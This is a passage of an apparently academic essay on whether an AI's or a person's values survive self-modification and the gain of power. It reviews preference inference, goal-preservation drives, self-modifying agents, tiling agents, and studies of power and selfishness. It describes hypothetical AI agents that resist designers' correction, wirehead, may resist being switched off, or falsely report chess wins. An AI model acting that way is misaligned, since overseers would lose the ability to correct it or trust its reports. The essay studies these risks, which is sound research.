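| To go on smoking | By reversing her goal, then acting like the woman in the first row | The reversed goal is to quit, and the craving wins |

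The third account is the wrapper that Hallquist's readers argued about, which assigns a reward to whatever she actually does. The fifth account negates both the rewards and the planner.

The sixth account does the same to the first. Suppose that walking past the shop scores 1 and buying scores −1 if she wants to quit, and that the scores are reversed if she wants to smoke. A planner that multiplies every score by −1 before using it turns the second set back into the first, and from then on the two women's reasoning is identical. In symbols, if −p is the planner that reverses its goal before applying p, then (−p)(−R) = p(R).

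Watching her for longer doesn't help, because the six accounts agree about what she would do in every possible situation. Asking her doesn't help either, because her answer is just more behaviour. Any reward function fits her policy if we pair it with a planner that ignores rewards. A machine that assumes nothing about her planner therefore cannot rule out falling short of what she wants by at least half the maximum possible amount.

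Scientists often prefer the simplest of several rival explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce the planner and the reward function. Any such program must be able to generate the smoker's behaviour. The third, fourth and fifth accounts need a program for her behaviour and very little else, so they are among the simplest in any reasonable programming language. The sixth needs only a couple more minus signs than the first. We therefore can't use simplicity to tell whether she wants to quit or to smoke.

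Armstrong and Mindermann also conjectured that the sensible account is more complex than the silly ones, partly because it has to include the exact size of each of a person's biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. An accurate model of a buyer would have to include differences like that. The conjecture is plausible, but the sixth account is a problem even without it, because a machine that believed that account would keep the smoker supplied with cigarettes.

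### What breaks the tie

Most of us would choose the first account, or perhaps the second, without any proof. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions", beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as reasonable thinking, which they cannot have learned from observation alone. For example, we assume that almost everyone wants something, that hardly anybody chooses the actions that least serve her goals, and that people care about more than the present moment. These assumptions rule out the last four accounts.

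The choice between the first two is harder, and common assumptions give opposite answers. Under Boltzmann rationality, people make random mistakes but choose better options more often than worse ones. A woman who buys cigarettes every Monday doesn't seem to be making random mistakes, so this assumption implies that she wants to smoke. If we assume that people give too much weight to the next few minutes, she may well want to quit. We could also assume that people describe their goals correctly when they are calm, but their accounts of their own values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions, which is the same problem as with the order of arguments.

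Examining how a person reaches a decision might help to identify her values. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob with a full house of kings and tens, when only four tens could beat her. If she calls, she may want money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and have inferred from his confidence that he holds the tens. Her reasoning differs between the two cases, so somebody who could read her algorithm might be able to tell which motive she had. They would have to know what each part of the algorithm means, though, which is much harder with neurons than with a program whose variables have names.

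The theorem about behaviour doesn't refute CEV, because CEV would also examine people's minds. But CEV relies on normative assumptions too. The smoker craves cigarettes and wishes she didn't. CEV would give priority to the wish, because Yudkowsky chose to have the AI make her more the person she wishes she were. No observation of the smoker could have shown him that this was the right choice.

More recent work is mostly about which assumptions to add. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that a person's behaviour doesn't fully determine her reward function, even if we assume that she plans well in a known way. If we add a reward for entering a situation and subtract it when she leaves, her choices will stay the same. Economists and machine-learning researchers have different conventions for removing this ambiguity.

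Rawat and Rust (2026) survey the two fields in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and describe some practical successes. Researchers working on Google Maps inferred travellers' preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. Both fields usually assume that people maximise something. This seems reasonable for drivers choosing a road, but in the smoker's case it assumes the point in dispute.

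Other proposals weaken that assumption. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) assumes that paying attention takes effort, so a person may choose badly because finding out more isn't worth it. Given observations from several environments, the method produces a set of possible answers about the person's goals and how much effort attention takes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers someone who is still learning how to get what she wants. If we assume only that she eventually learns to do well, we can discover her favourite action in each situation but generally not how she ranks the others. We could learn more by assuming Boltzmann rationality, but nobody knows the exact value of every action, as a perfectly Boltzmann-rational person would have to.

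*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) accepts Armstrong and Mindermann's result and proposes training a machine on tasks where we already know what people want. If we saw how the smoker fell short of goals we were sure of, we could better guess the goal we are unsure of. This seems the most promising of these ideas, but it assumes that she fails at quitting in much the same way as she fails at her other goals. Somebody also has to supply the first set of known goals.

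### What this means for lost values

The target has some meaning. On any sensible account of what the smoker wants, she doesn't want her house to burn down. Yudkowsky's Fred comes from a remote people who have never heard of AI or paperclips, but he still wouldn't want a machine to fill the solar system with paperclips. Yet calling the target "definite but unknown" goes too far, because it implies one correct set of assumptions and one correct order of reflection, which nobody has shown to exist.

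Human values are best described as an underdetermined target for an AI, because they give a definite answer only where all reasonable assumptions agree. This may be enough for Hallquist's "safe AI", which only has to recognise disasters, but probably not for his "utopia AI".

The same gap makes it hard to say when somebody has lost her values. Suppose the smoker takes a job with a tobacco company and, a year later, stops saying that she wants to quit. She has lost a goal if the first account was right, but if the second was right, she never had that goal and has only stopped pretending. Armstrong and Mindermann say that a machine overrides a person's reward function when it puts her in a situation where her behaviour serves that function badly, as manipulative advertising might. We can apply this test only after deciding which reward function is hers. The test is also very broad, since a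 machine that fails to make a person perfectly rational would count as overriding her too.

A change doesn't count as value drift just because the earlier self would have disliked it before reflecting. Yudkowsky imagines showing the America of 2000 to people from 1800, when even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. We don't regard its acceptance as a loss, partly because we think those abolitionists would have accepted it too if they had known more and thought longer. But they might have approved of some other changes if they had heard the arguments in one order, and condemned them if they had heard the same arguments in another. There may be no fact about whether anything was lost in such changes.

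Extreme cases are easier to judge. If a gentle man comes to enjoy torture, his earlier self would condemn the change after almost any course of reflection. But we still have to know that he was gentle to begin with. An official who was kind as a clerk and cruel as a minister may have lost his kindness, or he may always have been cruel and lacked the opportunity, and we can't tell which from his record. Premise 2 of the argument about human rulers, that human values do not survive the gain of power, is true of him only if he changed. If he was always cruel, a better way of choosing ministers might have kept him out of office.

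## When an agent keeps its goals while changing itself

According to Premise 1 of the argument about human rulers, a mind is Friendly only if its goals are good and survive its changes to itself. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that most powerful AIs would meet the second requirement without help from their designers.

### Why an agent would refuse new goals

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) described several tendencies he expected in any sufficiently advanced AI unless its designers explicitly counteracted them. One was to protect its utility function from modification.

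*AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009), the transcript of a ten-minute conference talk, outlines the reasoning. An AI with a goal will look for actions that serve it, including changes to its own program. These changes have unusually large effects because they last. Finding a faster algorithm will improve the AI's performance from then on, while accidentally changing its goals will make it behave badly from then on, as judged by its current goals. The AI therefore has reason to study itself closely before changing anything, write its goals down explicitly, and guard them. Omohundro gives the example of an agent that loves books. If a malicious arsonist talked it into wanting to burn them, it would spend the rest of its existence working against what it had cared about.

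He expected AIs to write their goals as utility functions because an agent whose preferences fit no utility function wastes resources. Someone with circular preferences between Memphis, New York and Chicago could drive around the three cities forever and never end up better off. Competitors in business and in nature exploit such faults, but only the ones they happen to notice. An AI that could inspect its own design might look for all of them before competitors could exploit them, at least where they took few resources to fix.

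LessWrong's page on *Preference stability* makes the argument with Gandhi and a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses it because he expects it would lead him to commit murders, which he regards as bad. Suppose a pacifist's present goals subtract one point for every killing. If he takes the pill, he will kill ten people and enjoy it so much that his new goals will add a point for each. Taking the pill scores minus ten by his present goals and plus ten by his new ones. He refuses because he decides by his present goals.

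| Choice | Killings | Score by his present goals | Score by his goals after the pill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse the pill | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Take the pill | 10 | −10 | +10 |

The pacifist chooses according to his current goals, and by those goals he would lose ten points by taking the pill. He knows that his future self would be delighted with it, but this doesn't count in the pill's favour.

An agent would keep bad goals for the same reason. If somebody slipped him the pill and then offered an antidote, he would refuse that too, because he would now want to kill, and taking the antidote would mean killing ten fewer people.

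But suppose the seller offered to prevent twelve murders elsewhere if the pacifist took the pill. There would then be two fewer killings overall, so a pacifist with exactly these goals would take it. He keeps his goals only because doing so usually helps him achieve them.

Omohundro recognised exceptions of this kind. An AI that was short of memory might delete a part of its utility function that it never expected to use. An AI in a conflict might add a desire for revenge and show this to its enemy, because an enemy who knows that it will retaliate whatever the consequences may leave it alone. He also mentioned an odd utility function that rewards an agent for the time that its stored utility function has the value zero, so the agent would do best by altering the stored function.

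Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, added cases with more human parallels. He thought a chess robot would normally resist being made to play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. But a system that had become very poor might accept money to start caring about a marketer's products. A defeated military system might prefer a partial change of goals to destruction, and a criminal system might agree to "rehabilitation" to stay out of prison.

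He called these situations rare and artificial, but they may be less rare than he suggested, because agents with rivals often face threats and bargains. An agent without rivals, which could include a world ruler, would have much less reason to trade its goals away.

### Three ways of looking ahead

Omohundro's argument assumes that the agent foresees what a change will do and judges the result by its present goals. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) shows mathematically what happens when either assumption fails.

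At each step, their agent's policy picks an action based on everything that has happened so far, and the agent then observes something. Its utility function gives each step a score between 0 and 1, and a discount factor, γ, makes each step count for less than the one before. If γ is 0.9, a score of 1 at every step gives a total of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − γ) = 10.

Every action also has a second part that sets the agent's policy or utility function for the next step. The agent can change itself in any way at any time. This exaggerates what a real machine could do, but an agent that behaves well with so much freedom would also behave well with less.

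A value function estimates how good an action is, counting everything that follows from it. Let u and π be the agent's present utility function and policy, and let u′ and π′ be the ones it will have after a change. E stands for the average over what might happen, and V for the value of all the later steps. Everitt and colleagues compared three value functions:

- Hedonistic: E[u′ + γV(π)], with each later step scored by the utility function that the agent will have by then.
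- Ignorant: E[u + γV(π)], with every step scored by u.
- Realistic: E[u + γV(π′)], with every step scored by u.

The hedonistic agent cares about how satisfied it will be, judged by its future standards. The ignorant agent uses its present standards but predicts its future as if it would go on acting as it does now. The realistic agent also uses its present standards, but it knows that a changed agent will act differently.

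Everitt and colleagues imagine an intelligent agent that plays chess through a text interface. A bug in the interface allows it to type a command that sets its own utility to 1, whatever happens. Suppose that it scores 0.5 a step on average when it tries to win, and would score 0.1 if it stopped caring about its moves. If γ is 0.9 and we count from the next step, the three agents see the bug like this:

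| Agent | Value of leaving itself alone | Value of using the bug | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 | Uses the bug |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 | Could do either |
| Realistic | 5 | 1 | Ignores the bug |

A hedonistic pacifist would also take the pill. An ignorant pacifist would see no reason to refuse it, because he would expect to remain peaceful.

The hedonistic agent's failure is the most worrying. Once it has permanently set its own score to the maximum, it may care only about surviving to enjoy it, which could make it hard to stop. Or it might not care whether anyone switches it off. The ignorant agent has no such aim, but it may wreck its own circuits because it doesn't realise that this would affect its play.

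Everitt and colleagues proved a theorem about the realistic agent. It assumes that the agent's first policy, π₁, is optimal by the realistic value function, and that neither the agent's beliefs about the world nor its utility function depends on whether it has modified itself. Let πₜ be the policy the agent has given itself by step t. Then, whatever the agent has observed up to that point, the action πₜ picks is exactly as good by the original utility function as the one π₁ would have picked.

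The proof works one step at a time. If a new policy would do worse after an observation that could occur, adopting it lowers the agent's expected score now, so an optimal agent won't adopt it. Any policy it does adopt must therefore also be optimal, and the same reasoning applies to the next change. Hibbard had proved in 2012 that at least one optimal policy would not modify itself. The later theorem covers every optimal policy of the realistic kind, so it holds however the agent chooses between equally good options.

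The theorem applies only to the course of events that the agent's own choices produce, so a later policy could be terrible in situations the agent will never reach. The theorem also assumes that the agent knows what each modification would do, an assumption Everitt and colleagues wanted future work to relax. And it doesn't rule out other ways of cheating. The agent won't rewrite its goal of winning, but it might hack the chess program to report victories it hasn't won.

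We can use the theorem to make premise 1 more precise. An agent's goals survive only if its later choices are at least as good, judged by its original goals, as those its original self would have made in the same situation. The agent can therefore rewrite its whole program, provided it doesn't behave any worse by those goals. This test is stricter than the wording of the premise in one respect, because an agent that kept its goals but damaged its ability to pursue them would fail.

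Even an agent that passes may not be one we want. If its designers specified the original utility function wrongly, the realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it. An AI whose utility function changes as it learns about human values has a similar defect. Any later version with different goals will do worse at achieving the AI's current goals, so the AI has a reason to stop learning. Designers could avoid this with a stable procedure like the one Muehlhauser and Bostrom mentioned, since learning would then serve the goal the AI already has.

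### Small mistakes that compound

Everitt and colleagues' theorem assumes an agent that always picks the best action, which no agent in a complicated world is likely to do. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) examines agents with bounded rationality, which make mistakes because their knowledge and ability are limited.

They modelled four imperfections. An agent might choose actions slightly worse than the best available, have slightly wrong goals, have slightly wrong beliefs about the world, or discount the future too steeply. In the first three cases, a number ε limits the error. For bad choices, ε limits the total value the agent may lose by its choice. For wrong goals, it limits the error in the score of a single step, and for wrong beliefs, the error in the agent's probabilities.

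The table gives the most each agent could lose, with figures for ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9. The maximum possible value is again 10.

| Imperfection | Greatest loss at step t | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly bad choices | The smaller of ε/γ^(t−1) and 1/(1 − γ) | 0.01 at step 1, and 10 from step 67 |
| Slightly wrong goals | 2ε/(1 − γ) | 0.2 at every step |
| Slightly wrong beliefs | 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) | About 1.65 at every step |
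| Too much discounting | Depends on the agent's discount factor and the correct one | Does not grow with t |

Only the first imperfection, choosing imperfectly, compounds. An agent that has slightly wrong goals but always chooses perfectly will protect those goals, so it stays slightly wrong. Likewise, an agent with slightly wrong beliefs will never change itself in a way that looks bad to it, and almost everything that is very bad looks bad to it. The agent that chooses imperfectly starts with the smallest loss in the table, but the upper limit on its loss grows about tenfold every 22 steps, until the agent could lose everything.

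This happens because of discounting. Suppose a change would ruin the agent completely from step 67 onward, a loss of 10 points as measured at that step. Measured at step 1 with γ = 0.9, that loss is less than 0.01, so an agent that tolerates errors of up to 0.01 may make the change. In general, a loss of δ at step t counts for only γ^(t−1)δ at step 1. The agent keeps this discounted loss below ε, so δ can be as large as ε/γ^(t−1).

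In this model, an agent that couldn't modify itself would be safer, as long as it kept to the same standard in every situation. A self-modifying agent is sure to meet the standard only at its first choice. After that, its modified version makes the choices, and the model doesn't require that version to be as careful.

If we cared as little about the future as the agent does, there would be no problem, because by its original standards it has lost at most 0.01. But designers often use discounting to make the calculations manageable, not because they think people at step 67 matter less. Discounting less would slow the decline. With γ at 0.99, the agent would need more than 900 steps before it could lose everything.

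Tětek and colleagues' bound describes the worst case. They constructed an agent that comes close to it, but they did not claim that every imperfect agent would decline like this. Their model leaves out anyone who could notice the decline and correct it. It also caps the size of each error, although a real agent might make many tiny errors and an occasional large one. They suspected that other realistic models would give similar results over long periods, but they did not show this.

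If premise 1 requires that nothing be lost, probably no real agent can be sure of satisfying it, however well designed. A more reasonable version would require the loss to stay small over the whole time that matters. That is still hard for an AI that rewrites itself thousands of times, and it would be harder for a person, who chooses much less reliably than the agents in these models.

### Trusting a successor

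A realistic agent that changes itself has to know how it will behave afterward. This is difficult when the change makes it more intelligent, because an agent that could predict a smarter successor's every action would already be as smart. So it has to trust the successor on more general grounds, such as the successor's goals and way of reasoning.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied this problem in 2013. They wanted an agent that would approve a successor with the same desirable property, which would approve another, and so on. They called these "tiling agents" because the property repeats over time, like tiles across a floor.

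Suppose an agent acts only when it has proved its action safe, and it wants to hand over to a successor that works the same way from the same axioms. The agent has to prove that any action the successor proves safe really is safe. Because they share their axioms, this means proving "if I can prove that an action is safe, then it is safe".

Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, rules this out, even though it looks trivial. A consistent system strong enough for arithmetic can prove "if S is provable in this system, then S is true" only when it can already prove S. The agent could therefore approve the successor's conclusions only by proving each one itself, which defeats the purpose of having a cleverer successor. LessWrong's page on *Tiling agents* calls the resulting lack of trust the "Löbian obstacle".

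*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) explains that delegation is harder than approving a single action, because the first agent must vouch for every judgement the second might ever make. A machine that rewrites its own code has the same difficulty, since it can't vouch even for the reasoning it used before the rewrite. To avoid this, its designers might allow it to rewrite only some parts of itself. Or it could use stronger axioms than its successor and prove that the weaker ones are sound, but then each generation could prove less than the one before.

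Logicians have also tried changing the rules of reasoning. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics economists and computer scientists use to model agents' knowledge and belief become inconsistent when an agent can reason about itself in this way. It proposes two replacements that avoid the obstacle and are still defensible models of human-like knowledge and belief.

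Another approach is to stop requiring proof. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for agents that reason with probabilities, but he didn't show that such agents would trust their successors. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches some results of that kind. In that paper, one agent trusts another if the first would not prefer to modify the second, given the chance. The two may be the same agent at different times.

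Their agents use updateless decision theory, in which an agent does whatever it would have wanted to commit itself to in advance. Omohundro's AI gives itself a desire for revenge. An ordinary agent may gain by doing this, because it would otherwise back down when retaliating would do it more harm than good. An updateless agent doesn't need to change itself, because it retaliates whenever it would have wanted to commit itself to retaliating.

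Demski and colleagues first considered an agent that chooses its whole plan at once, including how it will respond to anything it might observe. They assumed that the world is "fair", meaning that outcomes depend on what the agent does and not on how it thinks. A fair world might punish an agent for walking east, but not for running on a particular kind of chip. In such a world, the agent never strictly prefers a plan in which it modifies itself, because some plan without modification produces the same behaviour and so does just as well.

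They found this result unsatisfying because an agent that has fixed its whole plan in advance doesn't need to trust anyone, and no real agent could plan for everything at once. They then looked at an agent that makes one decision at a time, which can fail to coordinate with its other selves. Suppose it must press a red or a green button twice, and forgets the first press before the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other self probably pressed red, it will press red too and settle for $5. Such an agent might want to turn itself into a better planner.

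Demski and colleagues had to assume that this agent never falls into such traps to prove that it would not modify itself. They called the assumption "bold and unjustifiable" and went on to look for weaker ones. So the Löbian obstacle may be surmountable, but it is still unclear what would justify a powerful agent in trusting a successor it can't predict.

### When a goal's concepts disappear

An agent's goals may stop making sense even if it never wants to change them. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) studies agents whose goals are written in terms of a particular ontology, a model of what the world contains. If the agent adopts a better model, that model may not include the things its goal refers to.

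Suppose an agent believes in classical physics and aims to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. Then it learns quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, and its new model may not mention them at all. The agent hasn't decided to abandon its goal, but it no longer knows which states of the world would achieve it.

The agents in Everitt and colleagues' theorem avoid this problem because their utility functions score histories of actions and observations, which a new theory of physics doesn't change. De Blanc rejected this approach because we normally want an AI to change something in the world, not just its own observations. An agent that cares only about its observations is also vulnerable to wireheading.

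He suggested translating the old goal into the new model, and tried this on a very simple case. An agent thinks it is in a corridor with four places, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it discovers that the corridor has five places.

De Blanc's program searched for a way to match the places in the two corridors. A good match lets each model predict what the other predicts about where a step leads and what the agent sees. The best result from ten runs matched each end with the corresponding end, the second place in the new corridor with the second in the old one, and the fourth with the old third. It split the new middle place almost equally between the old second and third places. The agent's translated goal was therefore to stand at the right-hand end, as most people would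 expect.

If the agent's original goal had been to stand in the second place, it would have been less clear what to do. De Blanc's method would assign a value of 1 to the new second place and about 0.5 to the new middle place. This is a sensible compromise, but the original goal doesn't determine whether the middle place should be worth half as much as the second, nothing or the same.

De Blanc described his method as ad hoc, and it would be impractical for large models. A goal such as "benefit humanity" would presumably be much harder to translate than a place in a corridor, especially for an AI that came to understand minds and persons through concepts we don't have. Premise 1 requires an agent's goals to survive, but if several translations are equally faithful, there may be no fact about whether the goals have survived. De Blanc pointed out that humans face such crises too, and thought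 it might help to find out how they cope.

### Drift first, then freezing

In late 2008, during his debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky listed his positions without defending them in *What I Think, If Not Why*. One was about how he expected things to go wrong with AIs built by researchers with only shallow insight. Such an AI would at first improve itself haphazardly. Its changes would make it more capable overall, but some might also cause value drift. Eventually it would be intelligent enough to guarantee that further improvements left its values alone, and after that its values would never change.

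He contrasted this with a Friendly AI, which would never make a change that might alter its values, even at the start. He wanted a guarantee that would hold through a billion self-modifications in a row. The guarantee would apply to how the AI searches for actions, not to the effects of those actions in the world.

Yudkowsky's prediction of drift followed by freezing fits well with the later mathematics. The early AI resembles the ignorant agent, which changes itself without realising what the change will do, or the imperfect one, whose small mistakes compound. The later AI resembles the realistic agent, which would protect whatever values it had when it became able to protect them. It would have no reason to restore its original values, just as the pacifist would refuse the antidote after taking the pill.

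The freezing is less certain than the drift. Tětek and colleagues' bound rises more slowly for an agent that makes smaller mistakes, but it stops rising only if the agent makes none. A highly intelligent AI's values might therefore drift too slowly for anyone to notice, but still not stay the same forever. Yudkowsky's "guaranteed" improvement also seems to require something like the proofs that Löb's theorem obstructs. An AI could instead accept a very high probability that each change preserves its values, but even tiny chances of error add up. If each of a billion changes had an independent one-in-a-billion chance of altering the AI's values, the chance of at least one alteration would be about 63%.

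One reader of Yudkowsky's list doubted that self-improvement would get going at all. A program that learned to optimise one kind of loop in its code could improve itself a little and then have nothing left to improve. Another replied that a program able to learn this would probably be able to learn other things too. A third reader suggested that human goodness might work only at something like our present level of ability, and might produce something monstrous in an almost unlimited mind. Preserving the AI's goals wouldn't help then, because those goals would be good only in a weaker mind.

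### AI systems that help to build their successors

None of these models was based on present AI systems. Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, are trained on text and then trained further, and nobody writes a utility function into them. Researchers can describe a language model's behaviour as if it had goals, but there is no stored list of goals for it to preserve or for a programmer to inspect.

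Language models take part in changing themselves and in building their successors. According to *From Bounded Self-Refinement to Autonomous Research Loops* (2026), they routinely criticise and revise their own answers and train on data they have generated. They also rewrite their own scaffolding, the ordinary software around a model that lets it use tools and work through a task. Systems such as FunSearch and AlphaEvolve use language models to search for new algorithms, and some of the algorithms they have found now help run AI development.

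In an essay discussed in the same work, the AI company Anthropic describes this as a gradual handover. Before 2023, people wrote all the code for new AI systems. Then chatbots began to help, followed by agents that could write code on their own. Agents can now delegate work to other agents.

These activities differ in how much they could affect a model's goals. A model that revises an answer changes nothing about itself. One that writes better scaffolding changes what it can do, and possibly how it pursues a task, but not its training. Producing training data for a successor matters more, because the successor may pick up the model's habits, including ones nobody intended to pass on. A model could pass on its habits without wanting to preserve its values, so it would be closer to the ignorant agent than to the realistic one.

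Present systems also differ from the agents in the theorems because people can still correct them. A developer can test a new model, compare it with the old one and decide not to release it. Tětek and colleagues left out this kind of correction, so we can't use their bound to predict how fast successive language models would drift. But correction works only if people can recognise a bad change, which becomes harder as AI systems do more of the work and write more of the tests. Omohundro's argument applies only to systems that can foresee a change in their goals and judge it by their current goals, so we need experiments to find out whether a model would act to keep its values during training.

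## How human values change with time and with power

Wedrifid told Goetz that people don't keep the same values when they get power. To check this, we need to know how much values change without power, because a politician whose values changed over ten years in office may have changed because of age.

### Ordinary adult life

Much of the research uses a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who sorts what people care about into ten values, including security, tradition, achievement, benevolence and power. He groups them under four headings. Conservation covers security, conformity and tradition, and conflicts with openness to change. Self-transcendence covers care for other people and for nature, and conflicts with self-enhancement, which covers achievement and power. In his original survey, people rate 57 items from −1 (opposed to their values) to 7 (of supreme importance). In a simpler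 version, they read short descriptions of imaginary people and say how much each one is like them.

Researchers ask the same people the same questions years apart and look for two kinds of stability in their values. Rank-order stability means that, for example, the people who cared most about tradition at the start still do. Mean-level stability means that the group's average has stayed the same. If everyone in an office becomes more traditional by the same small amount, the average rises but the order doesn't change. If half of them become kinder and the other half crueller, the average may stay the same even though almost everyone's values have changed.

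Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues (2016), in *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, questioned 270 people in their twenties three times, at four-year intervals. The correlation between people's earlier and later scores averaged 0.69 over the first four years and 0.77 over the next four. If scores follow a bell curve, someone who cares more about tradition than another person does has about a 74% chance of still doing so four years later at a correlation of 0.69, and about 78% at 0.77. The chance would be 50% if earlier scores were no help in predicting later ones. On average, conservation, self-transcendence and power became more important to the group, and achievement became less important.

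Changes over longer periods are also gradual. In *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023) followed 242 German peace activists and sympathisers from 1999, when they were 28 on average, to 2017. Their scores in one survey correlated at between 0.48 and 0.69 with their scores in the next, three and a half years later. On a nine-point scale, the average importance of conservation rose from 4.67 to 5.16 over the 18 years. Self-transcendence rose by about 0.2 and self-enhancement fell by about 0.2, while openness to change dipped when the activists were in their thirties and then recovered. A representative sample of 19,566 Germans, surveyed over 26 years, also came to care more about conservation and self-transcendence and less about self-enhancement as they aged. Their openness to change, however, declined overall.

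A little over 40% of the variation in the activists' answers came from the same people answering differently at different times, but steady trends explained only about 3% to 5.5% of the variation. Some of the rest may be moods or careless answers, and researchers can't use a questionnaire to tell these from a real change of mind that lasts a few years.

Milfont, Milojev and Sibley (2016), in *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood*, also found that the values of 3,962 New Zealanders were highly stable over three years. *Intra-Individual Value Change in Adulthood*, a review of 25 adult samples, reports moderate to high rank-order stability even through potentially life-changing events. The changes in averages were small and seldom matched theorists' predictions. Jin (2010), in the master's thesis *Stability and change in values*, combined the results of many such studies and concluded that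 values are more stable than personality traits.

All these people were describing themselves, and someone might keep claiming to value honesty long after she had stopped being honest. *Rank-Order Consistency and Profile Stability of Self- and Informant-Reports of Personal Values* reduces this worry, because people's values as reported by others were no less stable over three years than their values as reported by themselves. But acquaintances can also be slow to notice a change.

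The desire for power may be an exception to this stability. Smallenbroek and colleagues describe a study in which Bardi and colleagues questioned Australian adults twice, two years apart. The correlation between the two sets of answers was 0.58 for self-direction, the most stable value, but only 0.26 for power. At 0.26, somebody who wants power less than her neighbour has about a 58% chance of still wanting it less two years later. This is only one study, but it suggests that choosing rulers who don't want power may not work for long.

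None of this shows value drift, since a 28-year-old peace activist might not have minded learning that at 46 she would care half a point more about politeness and social order. According to *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, only a handful of researchers have followed adults' values over time, mostly for three years or less. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* lists Schwartz's three likely causes of change in adults: events such as war or economic crisis, physical decline, and life events such as marriage or retirement. A rise to power would presumably count as a life event, but a representative sample of Germans contains too few heads of government to measure its effect.

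### Predicting one's own values

People seem to underestimate how much they will change. In *The End of History Illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) asked more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 how much their personalities, values and preferences had changed in the past decade, how much they would change in the next, or both. Young, middle-aged and older people all believed that they had changed a lot but would change relatively little in the future. Quoidbach and colleagues concluded that people wrongly think they have already become the person they will be for the rest of their lives.

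Jarrett (2013) pointed out in *"The end of history illusion" illusion* that this result relies on participants' memories of their past selves, and that nobody had measured how much they had really changed. If people exaggerate how different they used to be, their predictions of modest future change may be right. The slow changes in the German surveys make this more plausible, at least for values.

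The other objection, which Berreby reported from the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg, is that people can expect to change without being able to say how. Suppose each of five tastes, such as your favourite food or music, has a 30% chance of changing in the next ten years. Your best guess about each is that it will stay the same, so you should answer "no change" five times, even though there is an 83% chance that at least one will change. Berreby wrote that only one of the studies, on personality, compared past and future change on equal terms.

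We therefore can't be confident that people generally underestimate how much they will change. But a would-be ruler who promises that power won't change her is predicting the effect of something she has never experienced. Even if Ellenberg is right, the ruler can't know which of her values would change, so she has reason to want safeguards against her future self.

### What people do with a little power

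Psychologists have long suspected that power makes people selfish. In 1972 Kipnis linked power to a sense of entitlement and emotional distance from subordinates, and in 2006 Galinsky and colleagues reported that powerful people were less inclined to consider other people's points of view. But many experiments on power only ask participants to imagine having it or to remember a time when they had it. A participant who has just written about having power over someone can probably guess how the researchers expect a powerful person to behave, and may act accordingly.

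In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015), Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues recruited 478 business students at a Swiss university and randomly chose 162 of them as leaders. Each leader anonymously decided how to divide points, which were worth cash, with one or three followers who sat in the same room and had no say. By default, the leader got 220 points and each follower got 190. Leaders could instead give up 10 points to raise each follower's share by 20, or take an extra 50 points, which cost the followers 60 in total. Some leaders could also take an extra 150 points, which cost the followers 180. Both selfish options reduced the group's total earnings.

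Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues repeated the game at another European university with nearly the same design (*Does power corrupt the mind?*, 2019). The table shows how many leaders chose a selfish option. The Swiss figures are estimates from a statistical model, and the others are simple shares.

| Leader's power | Bendahan and colleagues (162 leaders) | Giurge and colleagues (149 leaders) |
|---|---|---|
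| One follower, three options | 39% | 24% |
| Three followers, three options | 61% | 26% |
| One follower, four options | 59% | 53% |
| Three followers, four options | 78% | 47% |

Having more options made leaders more selfish in both experiments, but having more followers did so only in Switzerland, so the second experiment confirmed half of the original result. Giurge and colleagues had excluded 14 leaders whose sessions were too small to guarantee anonymity. When they included these leaders, the effect of extra options was no longer statistically significant. They suggested that leaders may behave better when they can work out who their followers are. If so, that is a reason to worry about rulers who never meet most of the people they rule, but a result that depends on 14 people is weak evidence.

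Bendahan and colleagues also ran a longer experiment with 168 leaders. Before anyone had a role, the students said what a responsible leader should do. About 81% chose the default, 16% the generous option and 3% the selfish one, and everyone heard these results. Every leader then played five rounds with one follower. Next, 72 randomly chosen leaders got two more followers for five rounds, and then the very selfish option for another five. The other 96 continued as before.

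Among leaders who had rejected the selfish option when asked what was right, 47% of those with little power never chose a selfish option in the last ten rounds, compared with 19% of those with more power. Leaders who gained power also became more selfish over time. Their estimated chance of being selfish in all five rounds of a stage was 20% at first, 25% with more followers and 39% once they also had the fourth option. For the other leaders, it stayed at about 14%.

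Students who scored high on a test of honesty at first made fewer selfish choices, but gaining power increased their selfishness about as much as it did other students'. The effect of power was stronger in leaders with more testosterone, though the researchers only measured the hormone and did not change it.

### Three explanations

These results could mean that power changes people's values, or that it reveals values they already have. Outside the laboratory, people with bad values may also be more likely to seek power and get it.

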